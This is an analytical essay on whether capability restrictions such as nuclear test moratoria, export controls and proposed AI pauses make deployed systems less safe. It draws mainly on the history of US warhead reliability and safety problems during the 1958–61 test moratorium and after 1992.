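# Whether restricting capability research makes the systems still deployed less safe

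## The question and how to test it

Governments try to slow dangerous technologies by limiting what developers may test, buy, learn or study. Examples include nuclear test bans, export controls on missile parts and advanced computer chips, and proposals to halt AI development. A *capability restriction* is any such limit meant to slow growth in what a technology can do. It usually leaves existing systems in service and often fails to keep new ones out. *Fielded systems* are those in service rather than in development, such as a warhead on a missile, a reactor on the grid or an AI model with customers. Capability restrictions could make these systems less safe, because the tests, parts and advice that make a technology more powerful often also make it less likely to go wrong.

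In the strongest form of the argument, a government has decided to have a weapon, and no feasible restriction will change its mind. The restriction takes away its best test data, its foreign suppliers and its outside advisers. The weapon arrives late and is crude, but the government deploys it anyway because it prefers a crude deterrent to none. The restriction therefore delays the arsenal by a few years but leaves it more prone to accidents than it would otherwise have been.

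Feaver and Niou argued in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996) that the nonproliferation regime, by denying countries critical materials, makes states that defy it more likely to end up with unsafe nuclear arsenals. The United States could keep condemning such a state, attack it, or accept its arsenal and help make it safe. In their models, the right choice depends on how strictly the United States opposes proliferation, on the new nuclear state's size, affinity and tolerance for risk, and on how far its weapons programme has advanced. That last factor presumably matters because safety advice can help a country finish its first weapon, but adds less to the capability of a country that has already deployed an arsenal.

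The claim covers only states that defy the restriction. A count of accidents should also include states that give up their programmes, which have no weapon accidents because they deploy no weapons. So the remaining systems could be less safe even if the total number of accidents doesn't rise.

### Capability, reliability and safety

*Capability* is what a system can do when it works: the yield of a warhead, the range of a missile, the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can finish. *Reliability* is the chance that a system works as intended when it is supposed to. *Safety* is the chance that it does no serious unintended harm, whether or not anyone is using it.

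Nuclear weapons show why reliability and safety need separate names. Under the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". Peter Feaver has called these two demands the always/never dilemma. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thought this amounted to asking the military commands "to do the impossible".

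The "never" half of the rule is much stricter than the "always" half. For "always", assessors score reliability from 0 to 1 and often require 0.9 or above, which tolerates up to one failure in ten, according to *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). For "never", the Department of Defense counts anything above the energy of four pounds of TNT as a nuclear detonation. Before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of such a detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike, the limit is one in a million per accident. A further requirement, *one-point safety*, limits the chance of a significant nuclear yield to one in a million if something accidentally sets off the warhead's explosive at a single point.

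A dud warhead is useless, but it poses no risk of nuclear detonation. A warhead that would fire every time the president ordered it might also fire when its bomber burns on the runway. The Department of Defense distinguishes reliability, which is about what must work, from safety, which is about how things fail. Its engineers therefore add parts that make the weapon fail safely. A stronglink is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the firing system until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. A weaklink is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and it fails early in a fire, before the stronglink can. Similarly, a *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using the weapon without authorisation. Each of these parts has to work for the weapon to fire when ordered, so adding them can make it less reliable.

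Making a weapon safer can also reduce its capability. Insensitive high explosive resists shock and heat better than the conventional kind, but it is heavier and bulkier, and some weapon designs cannot accommodate it. A restriction that forced a country to build smaller missiles could push it towards the conventional explosive, while one that forced it to settle for simpler warheads might push it towards the insensitive kind. The definitions alone don't determine whether safety rises or falls when capability falls.

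The same distinction applies to AI. An agent that finishes nine tasks in ten is 90% reliable. Its safety depends on whether, for example, it deletes a customer's files when it fails the tenth, or breaks into another company's network to finish the other nine. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set, and it affects both reliability and safety. The stakes are probably highest for *frontier models*, which are among the most capable at a given time.

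### What a restriction can limit

A limit on testing lets a developer keep its parts and engineers but stops it from trying out what it builds. A limit on supplies withholds materials, components or machines, as the American controls of October 2022 did with AI chips bound for China. Limits on shared knowledge cover publication, training and technical advice. The most far-reaching kind bars people from working on a question at all. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check compliance with such a rule. Real proposals mix these types. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that combines caps on training, chip controls and research limits, and keeps today's AI in use.

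The type matters because it determines how easily a restriction can exempt safety work. A *safety exemption* is a clause that still allows the tests, supplies or advice that safety requires. Exempting supplies seems fairly manageable, since a regulator can permit a reactor's emergency pump and forbid its fuel. Exempting knowledge and research seems harder, because one experiment often produces knowledge useful for both safety and capability. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, expected limits on access to algorithmic insights to be "blunt". They also warned that capability restrictions can reduce legitimate use by more than they reduce misuse, and wanted them only where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and the restriction can be narrowly targeted. They were writing about deliberate misuse, not accidents, but the worry applies fairly well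 here too, since a badly targeted restriction may reduce safety work by more than it reduces capability.

### Routes to harm and routes to benefit

A ban does the most direct harm when it prohibits safety tests along with other tests. To check whether a warhead is one-point safe, an engineer would want to detonate its explosive at one point and measure what happens. A ban on every nuclear yield, however small, rules out this test if there is any chance of a yield. This may have affected the warhead of the Polaris missile, which the United States developed around the test moratorium of 1958–1961. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the period of GPT-4, similarly argued that a pause would limit alignment researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which would reduce the quality of their work.

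Losing access to parts and advice reduces safety more slowly. A reactor operator without its original supplier has to improvise spare parts and may never hear about faults that other operators have found. The countries that know how to build good locks and safe firing systems for nuclear weapons would mostly prefer that a newcomer not have the weapons at all, and they may refuse to help for that reason.

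Restrictions can also drive work into secrecy. People running a hidden programme cannot invite outside reviewers or publish its accidents, and they may avoid a useful test because someone abroad would notice. The same essay on AI pauses predicted that some research would continue in secret and some would move to countries with looser safety rules.

A developer whom the restriction has put behind a rival may also skip checks to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how fierce competition gives developers a reason to put most of their labour, human and AI, into capability and fending off rivals, and less into safety. The paper treats this pressure as a reason for everyone to hold back, whereas a critic of restrictions would treat it as a reason not to restrict. Which conclusion is right seems to depend on whether the restriction binds all the competitors or only some of them.

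On the other side, a restriction can mean fewer systems, because some developers give up and others can afford only a few. It can also mean weaker systems, which do less damage when they fail, and it can delay their deployment. And it can give safety work time to catch up. In a model that *Against racing to AGI* takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, deployment is safe only while a developer knows how to handle a higher level of capability than it has reached. If development runs twice as fast, AI systems at each level have half as long to help with safety research before stronger ones replace them. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, therefore lists the ability to restrain capability as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in safety and the ability to judge risk. Many people in the industry want at least the option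 to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

### Counting accidents

These routes pull against one another, and a little arithmetic helps in weighing them. The expected number of accidents in a year is the number of fielded systems times the chance that any one of them has an accident:

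expected accidents = number fielded × accident chance per system

Suppose a country would field a hundred systems without a restriction, each with a 1% chance of an accident in a year. The expected number of accidents is 1.0 a year. Under the restriction, the country fields only forty systems, and they are cruder. If the chance per system doubles to 2%, the expected number falls to 0.8, so the restriction has reduced the danger even though each system is less safe. At 3%, the expected number is 1.2, and the restriction has increased the danger. The break-even chance is 1.0 divided by 40, or 2.5%. More generally, cutting a fleet to two fifths of its size reduces expected accidents only if the accident rate per system stays below two and a half times its original level.

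But some accidents do more harm than others, so the calculation must include a third factor, the harm per accident. In the table below, an accident with one of the original systems does one unit of harm.

| Case | Number fielded | Accident chance per year | Expected accidents | Harm per accident | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Restriction, somewhat cruder systems | 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
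| Restriction, much cruder systems | 40 | 3% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Much cruder but also weaker | 40 | 3% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Somewhat cruder, with worse accidents | 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

Halving the harm raises the break-even chance from 2.5% to 5%, and doubling it lowers the break-even chance to 1.25%. The harm could fall, because a lower yield makes the worst accident smaller. It could also rise, because some safety features reduce the harm from an accident but not its chance. For example, some American warheads have a fire-resistant pit, a barrier around the plutonium that holds the molten metal long enough for a crew to put the fire out. A warhead without this barrier is no more likely to catch fire, but it contaminates more ground when it does.

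The factors also affect one another, which the table does not show. NTI points out that, in theory, a military can do the same job with fewer weapons if they are more reliable. A planner who wants 90 working warheads needs 100 at a reliability of 0.9, but 113 at 0.8. A restriction that lowers reliability could therefore enlarge the arsenal it was meant to shrink. *Risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a protective measure has made an activity seem safer, works in the opposite direction. A government that trusts its new locks and explosives might keep more weapons on alert or fly them more often, which would undo part of the safety gained from the better design.

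A test must also account for the time a restriction adds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a given AI model in the world, which builds up each month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down adds to the first danger without changing the second, unless safety research makes use of the extra months. In one of Gan's scenarios, a rule reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety work lengthens the time between automated software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points from a baseline of 75%. Across ten versions of Gan's model in which safety research does work, similar rules lower the probability by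 between 15 and 71 points. The scenario's inputs are judgments, not measurements, so these figures deserve little weight, but even with different inputs, the effect of slowing down in the model still depends on whether safety research works.

Testing this also requires deciding whose systems to count. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a cap on monthly risk in the leading country lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the worldwide chance of one, because a rival that keeps racing can catch up at a high level of capability.

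### Four questions for every case

The real cases seldom come with numbers as clean as forty and 3%. What the historical record can usually answer, at least in part, is a set of plainer questions:

1. Did the restriction slow capability?
2. Did developers field systems anyway?
3. Were those systems less safe than the ones that the developers would otherwise have fielded?
4. Was the restriction the cause?

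If the answer to the first question is no, it is hard to credit the restriction with any benefit, though it may still have done harm by pushing work into secrecy. The inquiry into that developer can stop if the answer to the second is no, and that answer counts in the restriction's favour.

The third question is easy to get wrong. It requires comparing a fielded weapon with whatever the same developer would have put into service without the restriction, rather than with a version of the weapon that lacks its fault. Unrestricted developers do not build ideal systems either. The United States tested nuclear weapons for decades, and by the Department of Defense's own account not every American warhead type has every available safety feature, because designers traded some of them for performance. Without the restriction, the developer might have fielded a safer design. It might equally have fielded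 larger numbers of a more powerful design with the same fault, or kept the old model for another ten years.

Nobody observes that alternative, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as the developer's plans from before the restriction or the record of a similar developer that escaped it. Comparisons with other developers can easily mislead. States that defy export controls may be poorer than states that comply, more afraid of their neighbours, or already less concerned about accidents, and any of these could produce an unsafe arsenal even without the controls. What happens after a restriction ends can be better evidence. If the developer regains access to tests or suppliers but doesn't fix the fault for years, then lack of access probably wasn't what had stopped it.

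## The 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium and the Polaris warhead

The United States held no full-scale nuclear tests between the end of October 1958 and September 1961. President Eisenhower had announced the halt on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain, but no treaty backed it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed the same month. During the halt, American laboratories kept designing warheads and the armed forces kept deploying them, so this is an early case of a government fielding new systems under a capability restriction.

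*Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) gives a detailed unclassified account of what happened to those warheads. Miller, Brown and Alonso all worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons alongside Los Alamos, and they wanted to persuade Congress not to tighten the existing limits on testing.

By their count, the US stockpile held 18 warhead designs in 1958. The military added seven during the moratorium and retired one, leaving 24 by its end. Four of the 24 had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. The military added ten more designs by 1964, and half of them had similar problems. About a third of all the designs that entered the stockpile between 1958 and 1987 needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve a problem. In three quarters of those cases, the problem was discovered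 only because testing continued.

Weapon designers concluded at the time that the moratorium had considerably slowed their work on fission and thermonuclear weapons, although they could still make militarily important progress without full-scale tests.

### How the Polaris warhead became unreliable

The W47 was the warhead of the US Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile. Before the moratorium, Livermore had not managed to make it inherently one-point safe, so an accident with its explosive might have caused a nuclear yield. According to the online encyclopedia article *Operation Hardtack II*, the laboratory discovered this during the last test series before the halt, hurriedly redesigned the primary (the fission stage that sets off the rest of a thermonuclear weapon), and planned to test the new version in a shot named Adams. Miller and colleagues don't mention that shot, but they write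 that the moratorium prevented the tests needed to develop an inherently safe design.

Livermore instead gave the warhead a mechanical safing device, which was meant to prevent a nuclear yield from such an accident until the warhead armed itself. Other weapons had used such devices successfully, and some still did in 1987. The W47's designers had "every confidence" that it would work.

The mechanism corroded over time, and in many of the warheads the laboratory sampled, it would not complete its arming operation. A large fraction of the W47s would therefore have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Engineers found no workable repair, so Livermore eventually replaced the primary with one it knew to be one-point safe, and it needed a nuclear test to certify the new design.

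Popular accounts often put the share of defective W47s at 75%, but Miller and colleagues give no percentage. A figure that high would have helped their argument, so its absence is a small reason for doubt, though secrecy rules may have kept them from printing it. Any figure also needs a date, because the share kept rising. The exact value would have mattered to a military planner, who would need 120 warheads to have 90 that work if a quarter were duds, and 360 if three quarters were. The public evidence from the laboratory supports only "a large fraction".

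The mechanism failed by leaving the warhead unable to arm. Its designers would have preferred this kind of failure, since the mechanism presumably still prevented a nuclear yield in an accident. The W47 therefore lost reliability but probably kept most of its safety. This was still worse than an inherently safe primary, because the warhead's safety depended on a moving part that stayed in place only until arming. But the main danger was that American leaders were relying on a deterrent that largely would not have worked.

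The W47 also had two problems with no obvious link to the missing safety tests. Maintenance crews noticed that its fissile material was corroding, and Livermore used a nuclear test to decide how much corrosion was acceptable. Another test showed that part of the primary was vulnerable to the effects of enemy missile defences. The warhead would therefore probably have needed repairs even without a moratorium.

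### A safer explosive that spoiled the yield

In 1959, two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people. The explosive involved was more sensitive than anyone had realised. Los Alamos had used the same type in the primary of the W52, a nearly production-ready warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile. The laboratory replaced it with a less sensitive and somewhat less energetic explosive. The moratorium ruled out a nuclear test, so the designers relied on computer calculations and experiments without a nuclear explosion.

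The W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962, about seven months after American testing resumed. Los Alamos could have tested the new version in that time, but its scientists were so confident in it that they waited. When they finally tested it, the warhead gave only a fraction of its expected yield, too little for military use. They redesigned it and tested it successfully within three months.

So Los Alamos had made the W52 safer to handle during the moratorium, but less reliable. The episode is weaker evidence against test restrictions than it first appears. The moratorium explains why the designers changed the explosive without a test, but it had ended by April 1962, so it doesn't explain why the Army received an untested warhead then. Miller and colleagues conclude instead that calculations and non-nuclear experiments were a poor guide to the effects of even a seemingly moderate change.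 They add that experienced designers in 1987 would not change a warhead's explosive without a nuclear test, despite having much better computers.

The W45, a Livermore warhead for the Navy's Terrier missile and other weapons, had a similar history. Livermore developed it partly during the moratorium and fielded it in 1962. In a later test under aged conditions, it produced half its expected yield because radioactive ageing had affected it more than the designers had foreseen. Five tests established the yields of its versions and how crews should maintain them.

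### Warheads that were not one-point safe

Other designs had faults that could have caused an accident. The B28 thermonuclear bomb was ready for deployment in 1958, based on tests completed in 1956. More than a third of the tests of this new generation of primaries had been one-point safety tests. But when scientists analysed the latest data, they realised that those tests had not covered the worst case and that a significant safety problem might remain.

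Production and delivery slowed drastically. The military effectively grounded the B28, and missions of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, went on hold in Europe at a time of high international tension. Weapon scientists then used data from an earlier test to switch production to a different, safer design without a new nuclear test. According to Miller and colleagues, the deployed bomb would otherwise have remained under onerous operating restrictions.

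This did reduce readiness, but it also shows that a military can respond to an unsafe design by handling the weapon differently. Keeping a bomb off aircraft makes it much less likely to burn on a runway. Estimating the accident risk from a test ban therefore requires knowing what the armed forces did once they learned of a fault, as well as whether the laboratories could repair it.

In 1961, Los Alamos concluded that the primary of another bomb, the B43, was not one-point safe under all conditions. Developing an adequately safe version took a long series of tests. The laboratory found one-point safety problems in four more of its designs: the W44 for an anti-submarine rocket, the W50 for the Pershing I missile, the B57 bomb and the W59 for the Minuteman I missile. All five designs also raised concerns about radioactive ageing. An aged B43 that Los Alamos tested gave half its expected yield.

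| Warhead | Problem | Mainly safety or reliability | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W47 | Safing device corroded and would not fully arm | Reliability | New primary, certified by a nuclear test |
| W52 | Safer explosive sharply reduced the yield | Reliability | Redesign, followed by a successful nuclear test |
| W45 | Half the expected yield after ageing | Reliability | Five nuclear tests and new maintenance procedures |
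| B28 | Early tests had missed the worst case for one-point safety | Safety | Switch to a design supported by earlier test data |
| B43, W44, W50, B57, W59 | Not one-point safe, and also affected by ageing | Both | Safer versions, developed or certified with nuclear tests |

These faults matter more for safety than the W47's duds, since an accident with one of these weapons could in principle have produced a nuclear yield. They are also harder to tie to the moratorium. Miller and colleagues write only that "some of the problems were the consequences of the Moratorium". The doubts about the B28 arose because testing before the halt had been less thorough than its designers thought. Uninterrupted testing might have exposed the other faults sooner, perhaps before deployment, but only if the same designers had first thought of the worst case.

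### Safety experiments during the moratorium

Some experiments on one-point safety went ahead during the moratorium. Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments* describes a series carried out by Los Alamos. The nuclear material either stayed subcritical, so any chain reaction died away, or became very slightly supercritical, so a chain reaction could briefly grow. Some of the experiments released a small amount of fission energy, which Thorn and Westervelt considered insignificant.

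A total ban on nuclear yields would have prohibited some of this work, so in practice the moratorium contained a safety exemption. The experiments helped to identify one-point safety problems in several weapons of the time, possibly including the B43, since the same laboratory reached its conclusion about that bomb in 1961. With full-scale tests suspended, Los Alamos may even have given safety more attention than it otherwise would have, though this is a guess.

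Faults were easier to find than to fix, and Thorn and Westervelt acknowledged that designers could make some of the necessary changes only after testing resumed in 1961. A safer primary still has to work when the weapon is used, and an experiment that releases almost no energy gives little information about that. The W52's failed test in 1962 showed how badly a change made for safety could affect the yield. Under the exemption, the laboratory could learn that a weapon was unsafe, but it then often had to choose between fielding an uncertain replacement and keeping the original under restrictions.

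Some later proposals tried to close this gap. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed a treaty that would allow unlimited tests below one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) at a special site, and an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check the stockpile's reliability. The one-kiloton limit would easily allow one-point safety experiments, because a weapon that passes one gives very little yield.

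Reliability was the harder part. Miller and colleagues argued that nobody could reliably predict a primary's full performance from a test below one kiloton. This objection is fairly convincing against the small tests alone, but the proposal included a larger annual test partly to address it.

### The dispute inside Livermore

In March 1987, Senator Edward Kennedy and five members of the House asked Livermore's director to make the physicist Ray Kidder available for a study. They wanted to know whether past problems proved that the stockpile needed nuclear testing, or whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and rebuilding old warheads would be enough. The director agreed, gave Kidder access to the relevant material and commissioned a separate report from Miller. Livermore produced both reports in the same month, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

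Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, examined 14 designs that opponents of a test ban often cited as proof that it would make the stockpile unreliable. He concluded that they had "little if any relevance" to the weapons in service in 1987. Kidder and other critics believed the laboratories had deployed the troubled designs without testing them thoroughly, so the problems were a poor guide to a mature stockpile. He thought the existing warheads deserved high confidence and were robust enough to rebuild without nuclear proof tests.

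Miller and colleagues replied that no nuclear weapon is ever thoroughly tested. A typical design underwent fewer than ten nuclear tests during its development and service life, far too few to estimate its reliability statistically. Designers could not try every temperature, age and storage history, and the military kept changing its safety rules and targets. In each of the troubled cases, they wrote, experts had believed the weapon was reliable and adequately tested when it entered the stockpile.

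Their best examples come from long after the moratorium. The W80, a cruise missile warhead, had passed non-nuclear tests at low temperature and was ready for deployment when a final nuclear test in the cold gave only a small fraction of the expected yield. A W84, another cruise missile warhead, gave a lower yield than expected after a year in service. When Livermore rebuilt the W68, the warhead of the Navy's Poseidon missile, with a more stable explosive, a test gave an acceptable yield, but it was lower than the designers had predicted and nobody could explain why.

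The reply shows that "thoroughly tested" is a matter of degree, but the laboratory's own counts suggest that testing history still makes a difference. Of the ten designs that arrived between the moratorium and 1964, five developed problems that needed further tests. Of the 11 newer designs in the 1987 arsenal, Miller and colleagues list three that had required additional tests. One of those, the W79, was an artillery shell that the laboratory had knowingly fielded with less capability than the Army wanted, and the W80's fault surfaced before deployment. That leaves the W84, and arguably the B61 bomb, in which a test revealed a milder form of the W80's weakness to cold. The numbers are small, but they fit Kidder's view that the early 1960s were unusual.

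Miller and colleagues had a better case about the longer term. Laboratories fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, but they relied on people who had learned from earlier tests to judge which fixes were sound. Livermore had begun to lose skilled staff after only three years of the moratorium. Miller and colleagues thought the ability to manage without tests might last as little as three to five years. Kidder proposed to address this with a funded programme to prepare the laboratories for a ban.

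The laboratories had an obvious interest in this argument because testing was central to their work. Miller and colleagues recommended that Congress consider an enlarged test programme before any new limits took effect. In *Warhead Politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, Sybil Francis traced their strategies to military demand, congressional support for competition and Livermore's position as the second laboratory. An advisory committee of the University of California, which managed both, backed their case for testing and rejected the accusation that designers had deliberately built weapons that would need further tests. The committee also agreed that designers could make warheads more robust if the military gave endurance a high priority, with some sacrifice in weight, size and yield.

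None of this casts doubt on the history of the W47 or W52. Kidder had access to the underlying records and disputed mainly what the failures implied for the future. He was also arguing against the apparent interest of his own employer, which suggests that he was sincere, though not that he was right. The argument continued after the Cold War. In 1997, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-267*, on a comprehensive test ban, included the 1987 Livermore report in its record. That same year, an article in *Nature* that appears on the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder* page argued for rebuilding proven weapons when necessary.

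### The moratorium or the decision to deploy

Without the moratorium, Livermore would probably have tested a one-point-safe primary for Polaris in time, and the later replacement proves that such a design was possible. In that sense the moratorium caused the duds, but they also depended on the Navy accepting a warhead with a substitute for the missing design. A risk was visible at the time. While the W47 was still in development, the Department of Defense had listed it among the designs that needed full proof tests under its criteria but had not yet had them. Weapon designers had also advised examining new designs with great care before they entered the stockpile.

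Delivery schedules made it difficult to hold a warhead back for more testing. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) described how staff at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, worked to a schedule based on a document that the president approved each year. They treated its dates as absolute requirements and, as far as Stevens knew, never missed one. When a later review questioned that record, two Sandia engineers documented that other agencies had caused every delay. People who took such pride in meeting their dates were unlikely to delay a missile warhead for another test, especially in the years after Sputnik.

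The same government imposed the moratorium on itself and approved the delivery schedule. It could have postponed the W47, or stopped designing new warheads while testing was halted. Waiting was also risky, since the United States would have relied on bombers for longer, and the trouble with the B28 suggests that this was not obviously safer. Still, officials had a choice that a country cut off by foreign suppliers may lack. The moratorium made it harder to build a safe and reliable Polaris warhead, and because officials deployed the W47 on schedule anyway, the fleet carried a growing number of duds.

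The military's priorities help explain why the moratorium mostly harmed reliability. Miller and colleagues wrote in 1987 that the Department of Defense's requirements ranked nuclear safety ahead of size, weight, reliability and yield. If a design could not meet every requirement, engineers were to protect the higher-ranked ones. This written ranking may be newer than the W47, but it matches what the laboratories did with both the W47 and the W52. A government with different priorities might have kept the yield and accepted the risk of an accident.

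The moratorium was less responsible for the warheads that were not one-point safe, and its effect on them is less certain. If Los Alamos recognised the B43's fault at the start of 1961, the halt delayed full-scale tests of a remedy by at most eight and a half months. It may have delayed the discovery of the fault by longer. No American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion by 1987, although several accidents had set off conventional explosive and scattered plutonium. Accidental nuclear explosions are so rare that their absence doesn't show how much extra risk those warheads carried in the meantime.

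A test halt combined with a freeze on new designs would have avoided the chain of events behind the W47, but it would not have revealed how older warheads were ageing. Los Alamos learned of the B43's low yield only by exploding an aged bomb, and the finding came as a shock because it applied to all similar weapons in the stockpile. Miller and colleagues wrote that if the moratorium had continued, the military might have kept such weapons in service beyond their useful lives.

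## Warhead safety upgrades since the United States stopped testing in 1992

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992. It kept several warheads that lacked safety features its laboratories had already developed, and some of those warheads are still in service. The halt in testing has lasted more than ten times as long as the moratorium that complicated the Polaris warhead, so any harm from it has had much longer to appear.

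### Three safety features and the B61 bomb

A warhead accident can cause a nuclear yield, or set off the ordinary explosive and scatter plutonium. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) describes three features that reduce these dangers.

The oldest of these safety features is enhanced electrical isolation, which dates from 1977. A barrier surrounds the circuits that detonate the warhead, and power can enter only through two stronglinks. One closes when an operator enters a code, and the other when it senses a trajectory that matches a real attack. Analysts were confident that a single stronglink would block stray energy in all but one in a thousand accidents. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same accident is one in a million, which is the official limit. A weaklink provides a backup if the warhead is crushed or exposed to extreme heat.

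*Insensitive high explosive* was introduced in 1979. Conventional explosive can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 or more. The insensitive kind has only about two thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive.

A fire-resistant pit has a metal shell that can withstand several hours in burning jet fuel. Rocket propellant burns hotter and may melt the shell, which also gives no protection if the explosive detonates. A detonation can contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one for a fire, so insensitive explosive prevents far more contamination than a fire-resistant pit does.

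Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, estimated how many nuclear tests it would take to add each safety feature to an existing warhead. Kidder, a Livermore physicist, had argued in 1987 that the stockpile could do without testing.

| Feature | What it does | Nuclear tests per warhead type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical isolation | Keeps stray energy from firing the warhead | None, because the parts lie outside the nuclear package |
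| Insensitive explosive | Keeps a crash or fire from detonating the explosive | About six, because the primary needs a new design |
| Fire-resistant pit | Holds molten plutonium in a fuel fire | About three, if the warhead already has insensitive explosive |

The original B61 bomb of 1968 had neither electrical isolation nor insensitive explosive. The B61-5 of 1977 was the first American weapon with electrical isolation, and the B61-3 and B61-4 of 1980 had insensitive explosive as well. No version had a fire-resistant pit. Kidder thought that adding one would require at least one nuclear test, and perhaps several, for each of the four versions he expected to remain.

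The latest major overhaul, the B61-12 programme, went ahead without any nuclear tests. It combines four older versions of the bomb into one at an estimated cost of $8.9 billion, according to *NNSA Has a New Approach to Managing the B61-12 Life Extension* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing office. The B61-12 has new safety and security equipment and a more accurate tail kit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads*. Engineers can replace electrical parts and locks during a test ban as long as they do not change the nuclear package.

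### The Drell panel and Kidder's count

Drell, Foster and Townes wrote for the House Armed Services Committee, which had appointed them in 1990 after the directors of the weapons laboratories raised safety concerns at a hearing. The concerns arose partly because better computers had allowed designers, in the previous three years, to begin simulating accidents in three dimensions instead of two. Although the United States was still testing at the time, it was these simulations that showed some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than anyone had believed.

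Drell and colleagues complained that the United States had for too long kept weapons that failed its own 1968 safety criteria. The worst example was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire could scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear yield. In 1980, a bomber loaded with these missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Livermore's director later testified that the wind was blowing along the aircraft, and that a crosswind would have engulfed the missiles in flames. SRAM-As stayed on alert for another ten years, until press reports made the issue public.

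In 1990, about half the stockpile had electrical isolation and a quarter had insensitive explosive. The panel wanted electrical isolation in every weapon, and the other two features in every bomb and missile that aircraft carried. It saw no technical reason for delay, but it didn't say how many nuclear tests the work would take. Marsh (1993) wrote in *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the Navy, that many readers took the panel's report to mean that safety ruled out a test ban for the foreseeable future.

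Kidder found that the number of tests needed depended heavily on how many old weapons the military retired first. Giving every remaining warhead both electrical isolation and insensitive explosive would take about 80 tests under the existing retirement schedule, or about 20 if retirement were faster. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered much of this retirement and took the bombers off alert. In a December 1991 update, Kidder estimated that 11 to 13 tests were still needed, all for three missile warheads: the W78 on the land-based Minuteman III, and the W76 and W88 on the Navy's Trident missiles.

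### The W88 warhead

The W88 got its conventional explosive in 1983, when designers could still test. With insensitive explosive, the Navy would have had to accept somewhat lower yields, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. Officials also thought that submarines protected the warheads from most fires and crashes.

Drell and colleagues worried that the missile's warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant can detonate. In a loading accident, the motor might explode and drive fragments into several warheads from the side. Nobody had the data to say how likely this was to set off the warheads' explosive, or whether such an irregular pattern of impacts could produce a nuclear yield. Kidder pointed out that the older W76, which the Navy had deployed in far greater numbers, posed the same danger. The panel had largely overlooked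 this.

| Change to the W88 or its missile | Nuclear tests needed, by Kidder's estimates |
| --- | --- |
| Attach the warheads after the missile is in its launch tube | None |
| Use a third-stage propellant that cannot detonate | None, though it would need missile tests |
| Substitute the W89, a warhead with all three features that was already in development | 3–4 |
| Design a new warhead with insensitive explosive | 5 |

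For the W89, Kidder counted one test to verify production and one to check the warhead in its new packaging and environment. Rocky Flats, the plant that made new pits, had stopped processing plutonium in 1989, so the laboratories might have to reuse pits from retired weapons, which would require another test. He added one more for contingencies. A year earlier, in a reply to Congress, he had guessed that a replacement would need only one or two tests, so these figures were rough.

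The Navy changed its loading procedure, and Marsh judged that this removed most of the concern. The new procedure did not address accidents after the warheads were attached. A safer propellant would have helped with those while reducing the missile's range by less than 4%, and a test ban would not have prevented the Navy from adopting it.

### Fifteen tests that nobody used

Congress wrote a safety exemption into the law that halted testing. The Hatfield amendment of 1992 banned tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 by the end of September 1996, with no more than five in a year. Each test had to help install a modern safety feature in a warhead that would still be in the active stockpile at the end of that period. The president could also request one reliability test per reporting period, and Congress could block tests of either kind. Marsh described Kidder's reports and testimony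 as the technical basis for the law, and the limit of 15 was slightly above Kidder's estimate.

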